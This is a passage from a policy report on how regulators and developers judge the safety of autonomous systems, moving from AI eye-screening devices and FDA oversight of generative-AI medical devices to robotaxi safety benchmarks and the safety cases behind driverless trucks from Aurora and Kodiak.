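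These figures don't establish that the newer systems are better, because the developers tested them on different patients and checked their results against different examinations. For example, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test, ten points more than IDx-DR found in the clinics. The experts in the laboratory test had graded the same photographs that the program analyzed, so they couldn't count disease outside the photographed area.

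One objection to approving a device on a single trial is that its accuracy may not carry over to other patients and clinics, and there is good evidence for this. When researchers ran seven algorithms on 311,604 images from nearly 24,000 American veterans, the algorithms' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, according to Retinal Physician. The study kept the algorithms anonymous, so it doesn't show whether the worst one was on the American market. In Thailand, a system matched specialists' accuracy but rejected between 8% and 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting.

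A large London study had more encouraging results. It tested eight systems approved in Europe on about 200,000 routine screening visits. They detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of cases that needed referral, and the results for each system typically varied by less than two percent across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. In London, at least, results differed far more between systems than between patient groups. One system wrongly flagged 4.3% of people with no visible disease, while another flagged 61.4%. A clinic that used the second would send its specialists large numbers of healthy patients.

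The English studies also tested a more cautious way to use such systems. The program screens everyone first, and people review every case it flags and recheck a sample of the cases it clears. In effect, it runs unsupervised only when it finds nothing wrong. The best of the eight systems could reduce the graders' workload by about 1.7 million visits a year, and the worst by about 570,000.

Europe already allows a similar division of labour for chest X-rays. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports on X-rays it considers normal without a radiologist and leaves the rest to people. The X-rays it clears are mostly easy cases, but they also include any in which it has missed a disease, and no radiologist reviews them. The safety of this arrangement depends on how strict the developer's threshold is for calling an image normal, and on whether anyone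 keeps checking the program's results.

### Keeping watch after approval

Regulators can argue that their control continues after approval. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and wrote rules for the whole category when it granted the request. Makers must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use and report confidence intervals. They must train operators, warn users about the device's limits, and define in advance which technical changes could affect safety. The rules set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the FDA must judge whether a given result is good enough.

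Later products, including new versions of the same device, can use the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics, IDx relied on the original trial in its later application for IDx-DR, arguing that the modifications didn't affect clinical performance.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for software that its maker expects to change repeatedly. The plan describes the changes and the tests each must pass, and once it is approved the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans deal well with the risk that an update makes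 a good program worse, but do nothing about the risk that an unchanged program becomes less accurate when its patients or cameras change.

Only monitoring can catch that, and missed cases are hard to monitor. A patient whom the program wrongly clears goes home satisfied and doesn't complain. If their sight fails three years later, the clinic may never connect the two events. The FDA's category rules for eye screening don't require anyone to recheck a sample of cleared patients.

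Rechecking also requires many patients. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 ordinary patients a year and has an expert review a tenth of those the program clears. At the trial's accuracy, the expert would find two or three missed cases among 76 people. If the sensitivity dropped to 75%, the expert would find about five. One clinic couldn't tell that increase from chance, but a national programme that pooled results from many clinics could.

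### AI that acts without a clinician

Accuracy thresholds fixed before a trial suit software that answers one question. Generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output, can accept almost any question, and its makers can't test every one. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might handle such devices. The agency says the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

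The FDA's discussion paper proposes ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Independence runs from giving general information, through directing someone to act and acting under supervision, to full autonomy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, in one FDA example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. In another, advice on adjusting a patient's background insulin ranks high even though it is only advice, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower its rank. The same distinction separates eye screening from defibrillators, and it seems right to make it explicit.

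The FDA is considering an approach to testing these devices based on medical training. Doctors pass exams on a sample of the cases they will meet, work under supervision and go through periodic reassessment. An AI device would likewise undergo standard tests of knowledge, safety and reliability. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside real care with its answers hidden. Some devices would not need a trial that follows new patients. Where there is no single right answer, the standard might be the judgment of a panel of clinicians, or what a median clinician would do.

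The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general "competency" and wants the FDA to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions. The Chamber represents companies that make these devices, but its objection is close to the reasoning behind the IDx-DR trial. A device can have a high average score on medical questions and still be bad at recognising a heart attack. However, a device that will talk about anything has no short list of tasks to test. Makers could solve this by restricting what it does. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a language-model device that works under a clinician's supervision, and Innolitics describes it as conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol.

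The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers and has lobbied for this trade, argues that a trial tests one version of the software at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. This is true of failures someone notices, but for silent ones the plan depends heavily on the sample reviews and on the FDA acting when the results are bad. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade, but the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

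None of this is likely to become firm policy soon. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA did put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported. By November it had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

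Some devices are reaching patients by other routes, including a state pilot in Utah that lets AI renew certain prescriptions. The FDA's own pilot, TEMPO, covers digital devices for chronic conditions. Participants must collect and report data from real use, and the agency may choose not to enforce requirements such as authorisation before sale. Four companies had joined by September 2026, two of them with generative AI products, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Unlike IDx, which had to finish its trial before it could sell its program in the United States, these companies may gather much of their evidence from American patients already using the product.

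## Robotaxis are asked to be safer than human drivers

Robotaxis do a job that people already do, so regulators have an obvious comparison in human drivers. IDx-DR was worth using despite the cases it missed, partly because many patients saw no eye doctor at all, but the alternative to a robotaxi is nearly always a human driver. People drive badly enough to support a simple rule of allowing robotaxis as soon as they crash less often than people do.

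In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment in a medical trial. Doctors sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. The surgeon thinks the evidence for driverless cars is now that clear. More than 39,000 Americans die in crashes in a year.

The victims of delay are also hard to identify. When someone dies in a crash that a robotaxi would have avoided, the police record an ordinary traffic death, and nobody blames the regulator who kept the robotaxi off the road. A death caused by a robotaxi makes the news. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long.

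### What waiting costs

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, tried to estimate the deaths caused by delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that their model doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. The user has to supply those assumptions, along with how much people will drive and how safe ordinary cars will become. The model then works out how many people would die each year with and without automated cars. Leaving aside any effect on how much people travel, the central calculation is roughly

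$$\text{lives saved per year} = \text{deaths without automated cars} \times \text{their share of miles} \times \text{share of deaths they avoid}$$

Kalra and Groves compared policies for releasing the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over 30 years, it always saved at least as many lives as the stricter policies, and in some cases over half a million more.

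RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) examines 500 possible futures and works through two examples. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of American miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they drive 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

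Cars that are only slightly better than people save very few of those 1.1 million lives. If the cars' safety and their share of miles both grow steadily, and deaths would otherwise stay constant, only about 7% of the benefit comes before 2035. The rest comes later, from very safe cars that are already common because sales began early. The main reason to allow mediocre cars is therefore to get good ones into wide use sooner.

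It depends partly on whether the cars need wide use to improve. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without wide use was implausible, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, may have achieved it. By January 2025 its vehicles had covered 56.7 million miles with no human driver on board, about as far as Americans drive every ten minutes. Yet Waymo's researchers already put its rate of serious-injury crashes 85% below the human rate, according to the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). If that is right, a regulator who insists on a much safer car may not have to wait decades for one, at least in the kinds of city where Waymo operates.

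The argument also assumes that crashes by early cars won't turn people against the technology. Kalra had doubts about this and warned that a major backlash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, when the report came out. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced it.

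### Which human the machine has to beat

"Safer than a human driver" can mean very different things, because some drivers are much more dangerous than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that sober, attentive people drive nine-tenths of all miles and crash once per million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted people drive the rest and crash 11 times per million. The average is then two crashes per million miles, twice the rate of the careful drivers.

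| Standard for the machine | Most crashes allowed per million miles | Effect on a careful driver's risk after switching |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average driver | 2.0 | Doubles |
| 10% safer than average | 1.8 | Rises by 80% |
| As safe as a careful driver | 1.0 | No change |
| 75% safer than average | 0.5 | Halves |
| 90% safer than average | 0.2 | Falls by 80% |

A robotaxi's effect on safety depends on who would otherwise have driven. It may replace a drunk person driving home or a sober professional taxi driver. A machine 10% safer than the average human driver would reduce crashes if it replaced all drivers equally, but increase them if it mostly replaced careful ones.

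European Union law uses a fairly lenient comparison. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on approving fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under that definition, a robotaxi only has to be as safe overall as a human-driven taxi in similar conditions.

In 2017, a German government ethics commission asked for a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving should do less harm than human driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) notes that how much safer the cars must be remains an open question.

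British law sets a stricter human benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Law Commissions, which advise the government on law, had put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

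In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed requiring self-driving cars to be only as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that inventing one would delay cars that might save lives. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, so nobody can convert the British standard into a crash rate. It had good reasons: early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet such a target, local crash records are sometimes unreliable, and crashes happen only after a vehicle is on the road, too late to help decide whether to authorise it.

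The department wants to judge behaviour instead. Its ten draft principles include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably. British officials have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, compares the system with a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

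The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. This assumption is less reasonable for a machine than for a person who passes a driving test, because the examiner can take for granted that a person recognises a child or a fallen tree.

The United Nations has adopted much the same standard. In June 2026, its vehicle forum approved rules that require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that one version will bind places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. The United States, China and Canada can choose whether to adopt a parallel version. The binding version is not yet in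 force, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object.

The UN rules set no fixed performance figures. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could compare their system with a model of such a driver, check it against a set of behaviours, or both. The strictness of the standard will therefore depend a good deal on how each manufacturer defines that driver and on whether regulators are willing to reject a weak definition.

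### How a model driver works

Waymo's model driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents someone who is sober and already looking at the danger. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes how it brakes harder and harder up to a maximum and can also steer out of the way.

Waymo compares its system with NIEON, a model of a human driver, in situations where another road user creates the danger. The comparison covers both collisions and collisions likely to injure someone. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers based the model's response times on people who had their eyes on the road. They can make the test stricter by having the model respond sooner, much like choosing a better percentile of human drivers.

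A small difference in response time can determine whether a driver avoids a crash. Suppose a car pulls out 25 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour, which can slow by 7 metres per second each second. A driver who brakes after 0.8 seconds stops with about a metre to spare, while one who brakes after 1.5 seconds hits the car at about 24 miles per hour. A robotaxi that hit the car at 15 miles per hour would do worse than the first driver but better than the second.

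NIEON is a demanding standard in that no real person pays attention all the time, but it only measures how well a vehicle responds to danger that someone else has created. Careful drivers also avoid dangerous situations, for example by slowing down beside parked cars. Waymo therefore combines this test with other acceptance criteria.

### Why a small improvement may not be enough

People who drive accept a risk they partly control, but a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi never agreed to that risk. Chauncey Starr (1969), an American engineer, argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that people tolerate much larger risks from activities they choose than from ones others impose on them. On that view, a robotaxi company should have to meet a higher standard than a person who risks mainly their own life.

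This argument is weaker for robotaxis than for a new chemical plant, because human drivers already impose a risk on pedestrians. A pedestrian has a much stronger complaint if robotaxis increase that risk, which could happen even while the average risk falls. For example, if human drivers in a city seriously injured 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis driving the same distance injured 35 occupants and 45 pedestrians, total serious injuries would fall by a fifth, but serious injuries to pedestrians would rise by half.

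The EU's definition of unreasonable risk counts occupants and other road users together, so on its face it would allow risk to shift from one group to the other. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which seems fairer. There is no sign of such a shift at Waymo, which claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

Another objection is that even a safer machine will kill some people whom a human driver would not have killed. Many people find that kind of harm especially hard to accept. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to choose between two vaccines. One failed 2% of the time, while the other failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People tended to prefer the first, although it was about twice as likely to fail them. A government that followed this preference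 would let more people die.

Schneier also quotes a writer whose book *Driving Intelligence* is forthcoming, and who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as automated vehicles have. But the people who monitor trials mainly look at whether patients who get the drug do worse than patients who don't, and some deaths are normal in a trial of a cancer drug. The comparison does raise a fair point about consent, since patients in a trial have agreed to take part, while the other people on the road with a robotaxi have not.

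The best reason to demand that robotaxis be much safer than human drivers is that nobody knows a new machine's true crash rate. If an estimate could easily be wrong by 30%, a car that appears 10% safer than people may be more dangerous, so a regulator may have to ask for evidence of a large improvement to be confident of even a small one. Robotaxis in a fleet also run the same software, so one bad update could put thousands of passengers at risk at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

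### How much safer people say it should be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) concluded from a survey of 499 people in China that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones. Some participants rated a series of risks from ordinary cars, such as a death rate of one person in 10,000 per year, and the others rated the same risks from self-driving cars. For each risk, they chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers derived the figure from these ratings by working out how much lower the death rate from self-driving cars had to be for the same share of people to accept it.

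Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The Koreans' answers implied that self-driving cars should be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers for deaths and 4.0 times as safe for injuries. The figures for China were 4.7 and 2.4. Interviewers had approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls, so neither sample represents its country.

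The researchers checked the result by asking 120 young South Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They were about as willing to ride in it as another group had been to ride in an ordinary taxi, although they still felt more fear. People were clearly less willing when the self-driving taxi was only as safe as the average driver. This supports the idea that people want self-driving taxis to be safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that they have to be five times as safe, because the researchers didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

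Four times as safe means 75% fewer deaths, so these participants were asking for roughly the middle policy in RAND's comparison. They also wanted ordinary cars to be much safer than they were. South Korea's actual traffic death rate was about eight times the highest rate that half the Korean participants would accept from ordinary cars. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the corresponding limit. People may still take risks when they travel that they call unacceptable in a survey.

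Shariff and colleagues ran three studies with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first, they asked 873 people how safe a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be, compared with the average human, before they would ride in it. Another 872 people answered the same question about a human driver. Only 11% were willing to ride in a self-driving car that would avoid 10% of accidents. At higher levels of safety, people were generally more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car.

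The participants also thought highly of their own driving. The typical participant believed 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded more of self-driving cars. This doesn't prove that they overrated themselves, because most drivers really are safer than average when a few dangerous ones cause many of the crashes. In the invented example above, half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like the careful majority.

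That excuse doesn't apply to the second study, which asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The typical answer was 76%, but most people can't be in the safest quarter. Many of them therefore probably underestimate how much they would gain from a machine only slightly safer than the average driver.

Yet correcting this belief may not make people more willing to ride. In the third study, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that people tend to overrate themselves. On average, they ranked their own driving at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also asked less of human drivers, but what they asked of self-driving cars did not clearly change. This suggests that distrust of self-driving cars matters more than people's high opinion of their own driving.

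In this last study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than about 79% of drivers on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. A good human driver already meets the 79% standard, though Shariff and colleagues say such demands may be unrealistic. The standard seems close to the British idea of "careful and competent" driving, and may be well below four or five times as safe as average. Across the surveys, people want more from a machine than from a person, but how much more depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

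### What people accept in practice

Waymo's mileage shows that many people will ride in a robotaxi. It doesn't show that the survey answers were exaggerated, because its cars may already be as safe as respondents demanded. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) reports that by October 2025 Waymo was claiming 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which would make its cars about 11 times as safe by this measure. Ridership so far therefore can't show whether people would accept a car that was only 10% safer. It also reflects only the choices of people who wanted a ride, not the views of others on the road, such as cyclists.

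Evidence from Britain, where no large robotaxi fleet operates yet, suggests that the public might accept a safety margin smaller than fivefold. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops on the careful and competent standard and found moderate support for it, which grew once participants understood that the standard was higher than that of an average driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it, although people who answer consultations are rarely typical. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that safety wasn't a priority for many people, but that promising more than careful and competent driving could increase support significantly.

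Early crashes can damage trust. The share of Americans who told the American Automobile Association that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona between the two surveys. Liu and colleagues argue that RAND's 10% policy could backfire because the cars would still cause many crashes, and people react more strongly to these than to crashes caused by human drivers. They also accept that a fourfold or fivefold requirement could lead to many deaths, and suggest a requirement between the two.

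So far, a bad crash has done more lasting damage to the company responsible than to the industry. Waymo kept expanding after the death in Arizona and after its competitor Cruise lost its California permit for driverless passenger service in 2023.

A backlash would have to be severe to cancel the benefits in RAND's first example. Under the same rough assumptions as before, releasing the cars in 2020 would save more lives than waiting until 2040 unless crashes by early cars delayed adoption by about 15 years. If companies could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 without selling them widely, a delay of about ten years would cancel the benefits. Regulators therefore gain less from allowing mediocre cars first when very safe ones will be available sooner.

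## Driverless trucks rest on a reviewed safety argument

A company about to launch its first driverless truck can't compare the truck's crash rate with that of human drivers, because the truck has driven so few miles without a driver. When Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, its system had covered just over 1,200 driverless miles (Aurora, 2025). The route is a little over 200 miles long, so this amounted to five or six one-way trips. Even if the system completed them all without a crash, the rule of three only puts its crash rate below about one in 400 miles.

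Test miles with an operator in the cab are much easier to collect than driverless miles, but they partly measure the operator's skill. Aurora relied on its safety case instead. Its engineers set out what would have to be true for the trucks to be acceptably safe on that route, broke that down into smaller and smaller claims, and gathered evidence for each one.

A safety case would be worth having even if crash data were plentiful. A crash rate reflects the software, roads and weather in which it was measured. If a company rewrites its braking software, the old rate may no longer apply, and engineers can't tell from the rate alone how much of it still holds. With a safety case, they can find the claims that depended on the old software and test those again.

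A crash rate can also be low while a serious fault goes unnoticed. A flaw in a truck's backup steering motor, for example, won't show up in the crash record until the main motor fails. Other dangers are hard to measure as a rate, such as a hacker sending the truck a false command or managers ignoring an employee who reports a hazard. A developer who could launch based on a good crash rate alone would have little reason to investigate any of these.

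Aviation regulators already partly accept this, since for software they rely on careful development rather than a failure rate. But aircraft software developers can specify in advance what their software should do. Aurora specifies behaviour in advance only for fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light. Within those rules, the system learns to drive from how expert drivers behave, so the company needs other evidence about what the system will do.

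### Building and closing the argument

Aurora groups its claims under five principles:

| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck drives well when everything works | Tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads |
| Fails safely | The truck notices a fault and gets out of traffic | Fault detection, backup steering and brakes |
| Continuously improves | The company notices rising risk before it causes a crash | Trends in measures such as hard braking |
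| Resilient | The truck and the company can cope with attacks, misuse and crashes | Security assessments, practice for emergencies |
| Trustworthy | The company manages safety properly | Audits, staff surveys, protection for people who report concerns |

One part of failing safely is coping with a burst tyre. The claim that the truck can do this depends on at least three others: that it can detect the damage, tell which of its other systems still work, and reach a place out of traffic. Engineers turn claims like these into requirements they can test. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, reported in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that by May 2025 the safety case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

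That is about 270 tests per requirement. The list of requirements matters more than the number of tests, because a thousand versions of an easy lane change would add little. The list won't include hazards that nobody has thought of.

When the system meets a requirement, Aurora's engineers record the evidence and close the claim. Otherwise, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or ask its Safety Review Board, made up of its own senior leaders, to accept the risk as it stands. Aurora can therefore close its safety case without the system passing every test. This is defensible, since no regulator discussed in this report demands zero risk, but the FAA publishes the failure rates it tolerates, and outsiders can't see which risks Aurora's board accepted.

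If a claim fails, the company can also narrow the operating domain. Aurora knew its trucks couldn't handle ice, so it keeps them off icy roads. Similar limits on driving in fog, rain and high winds idled the fleet roughly 40% of the time in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026). A company that treated its safety case as a formality would probably have run its trucks more often.

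### What UL 4600 requires

The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Developers who follow it must write a safety case with explicit claims, reasoning and evidence. The standard lists the subjects they have to cover, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby, along with many specific hazards and mistakes to consider. Developers can leave some of these out if they justify doing so.

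UL 4600 requires developers to define acceptable risk themselves and defend their definition. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. This makes the standard usable for very different machines, but two companies can both follow it while accepting different levels of risk.

Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after launch. Aurora gives hard braking as an example. One hard stop may be the right response to a car that cuts in, but if hard stops become more frequent, something has changed and engineers should find out what. This continued measurement is an advantage over a one-off trial like the one for IDx-DR.

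Finally, an independent assessor has to review the case. The assessor can work for the same company as the people who built the system and wrote the argument, but must be separate from them. The standard is voluntary in the United States, and Aurora lists it among those that apply to self-driving technology.

### Nowhere safe to stop

A fully loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car, so at the same speed it carries about 20 times the energy into a crash. It also takes longer to stop. Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 miles per hour. If a loaded truck slows by 4 metres per second each second and a car by 7, the truck travels about 105 metres after the brakes take hold and the car about 60. (These braking rates are only illustrative.)

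The truck therefore has to detect hazards sooner. Aurora's long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can track objects more than 450 metres away, which gives the truck about 15 seconds to respond at cruising speed. The sensors on Aurora's newer trucks reach up to a kilometre, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

When something goes wrong on a city street, a robotaxi can often stop where it is and only delay the traffic behind it. A truck that stops in a motorway lane may cause a worse crash than the one the stop was meant to prevent. After a fault, it has to keep driving until it is out of traffic, perhaps with a failed computer or a burst tyre. The Trident's automatic landing system also had to keep working after a fault close to the ground, and Aurora's solution is similar. Its trucks have backups for steering,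 braking, power, communication and computing. Where possible, they leave the highway and stop at a chosen spot on a smaller road alongside, because even the shoulder is dangerous.

Remote staff can advise the truck but can't drive it, so safety depends on the backups working when a main system fails. Aurora says the risk of a single cause disabling both a main system and its backup is very small, but gives no figure. Aviation engineers know that one shared power supply can invalidate such an estimate. A safety case still needs numbers, and an aviation-style failure rate would make Aurora's claim much easier to judge.

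In other ways trucks have an easier job than robotaxis. Aurora's first routes run between terminals outside dense urban areas, and pedestrians are rare on highways. But ordinary driving therefore produces little evidence about pedestrians. To collect data on people lying in the road, Aurora has to stage encounters on test tracks.

### Replaying 29 fatal crashes

For evidence, Aurora studied fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its launch route between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 cases, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. Engineers recreated these in simulation, and Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented all 29.

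This is good evidence that the system avoids some of the mistakes that kill people. It doesn't get tired or look at a phone, so it would be worrying if it had repeated even a few of these crashes. But if the 29 were a random sample of the fatal crashes that truck drivers start on this route, a system that fails to prevent about one in ten could still get a perfect score. The result also depends on how closely the simulation matches crashes the engineers knew only from records. Aurora hasn't described any safeguard like the outside contractor who locked IDx's software before its trial.

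The bigger problem is that every crash in the sample began with a human mistake. A machine may make mistakes that people hardly ever make, such as misreading an unusual load on the truck ahead, and records of human crashes will contain few of those. A system that prevented all 29 crashes but caused 40 new ones over the same distance would get a perfect score on this test and make the road more dangerous. Aurora also tests its system on thousands of variations of the crash types that American regulators have catalogued, but that catalogue describes human-driven vehicles too.

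### The launch and the observer

Aurora had planned to launch by the end of 2024, but that October it postponed the date to April 2025 (ABC News, *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April*, 2024). The postponement is modest evidence that an unfinished safety case can delay a launch, although engineering projects run late for many reasons.

In the first weeks, an observer rode in the back seat on some trips. Then PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained some prototype parts. In mid-May, after the trucks had covered more than 6,000 driverless miles, Aurora agreed to move the observer to the front. Urmson maintained that the change wasn't needed for safety and that the observer would not operate the truck.

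PACCAR may have doubted one of its own parts or worried about its liability. Either way, a business partner that knew the vehicle well wasn't willing to rely on Aurora's argument alone, and its intervention was the outside check that changed how the trucks operated. Neither Texas nor the federal government had to approve the safety case before the launch, though Texas has since begun to require authorisation for driverless vehicles.

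Whether the trucks were running unsupervised after that depends on what the person in front was there to do. According to Overdrive, an official of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, a truck inspection association, said the legal limits on driving hours apply to a safety driver who may need to take over, but not to an observer who doesn't interact with the vehicle. Aurora classed the people in its trucks as observers. But they held commercial driving licences, and it is hard to believe that a qualified driver would sit still while the truck drifted towards a barrier.

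Aurora now has trucks that don't need an observer. It launched a second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026, using a different manufacturer's vehicle, after completing a safety case for the new truck and hardware. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride in the back on longer routes to help with problems such as a burst tyre, but won't monitor the driving. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

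### What 440,000 miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Aurora's system had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles, according to Aurora (2026). More than half of those miles were completed while observers were riding in front. In February, when the total was about 250,000, the company reported no collisions attributed to its system, which does not rule out collisions that other people caused.

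For fatal crashes, the mileage shows almost nothing. Even if none of those miles included one, the rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{440{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{147{,}000}$$

With no fatal crashes in 440,000 miles, the driverless trucks' fatal crash rate is below about one in 147,000 miles, with 95% confidence. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once in 60 million miles, so this upper limit is about 400 times the human rate. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 93% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, and a fleet a hundred times as deadly would have had about an even chance.

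The driverless miles so far are better evidence about common failures. If the trucks often drifted out of their lane or braked for shadows, someone would have noticed by now. But Aurora's case that its trucks won't kill people still has to rest almost entirely on the safety argument it made before driverless operations began.

### What "93% complete" means

Kodiak, another American developer of driverless trucks, publishes the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers materially complete. This measure of readiness for long-haul highway driving was 93% at the end of August 2026, up from 84% in February (Kodiak AI, 2026).

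This figure measures progress on paperwork and engineering tasks, not how safe the truck is. Kodiak hasn't described any weighting, so a claim about the brakes may count no more than one about staff training. A case could be 99% complete when the only claim still open is that the truck can stop in time. Most of the work remaining in September was final verification and validation, the tests most likely to find problems. They check whether the system meets its requirements and whether it works on the road.

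Kodiak also told investors that it expected to finish the safety case and launch before the end of the year. Businesses normally plan launch dates, but a set date is hard to reconcile with a process that is supposed to be able to conclude that the trucks aren't ready. If the last tests go badly in December, managers will have to choose between acting on the evidence and keeping a public promise. Aurora faced a similar choice in 2024 and postponed its launch, which is somewhat reassuring.

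By the end of October, the figure had reached 99%, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), and Kodiak said it would start driverless highway service only once the case was complete. It plans to carry IKEA freight on the highway between Dallas and Houston. On 1 December, it was still approaching its highway debut, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026).

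Kodiak's trucks have worked without drivers since December 2024 in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, customers had 37 of them, and the trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work. These trucks run at low speed, and Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. For a new environment, it can reuse much of the earlier argument, such as how the computers detect faults, but not a claim that the truck can safely stop where it is if that claim depended on slow traffic.

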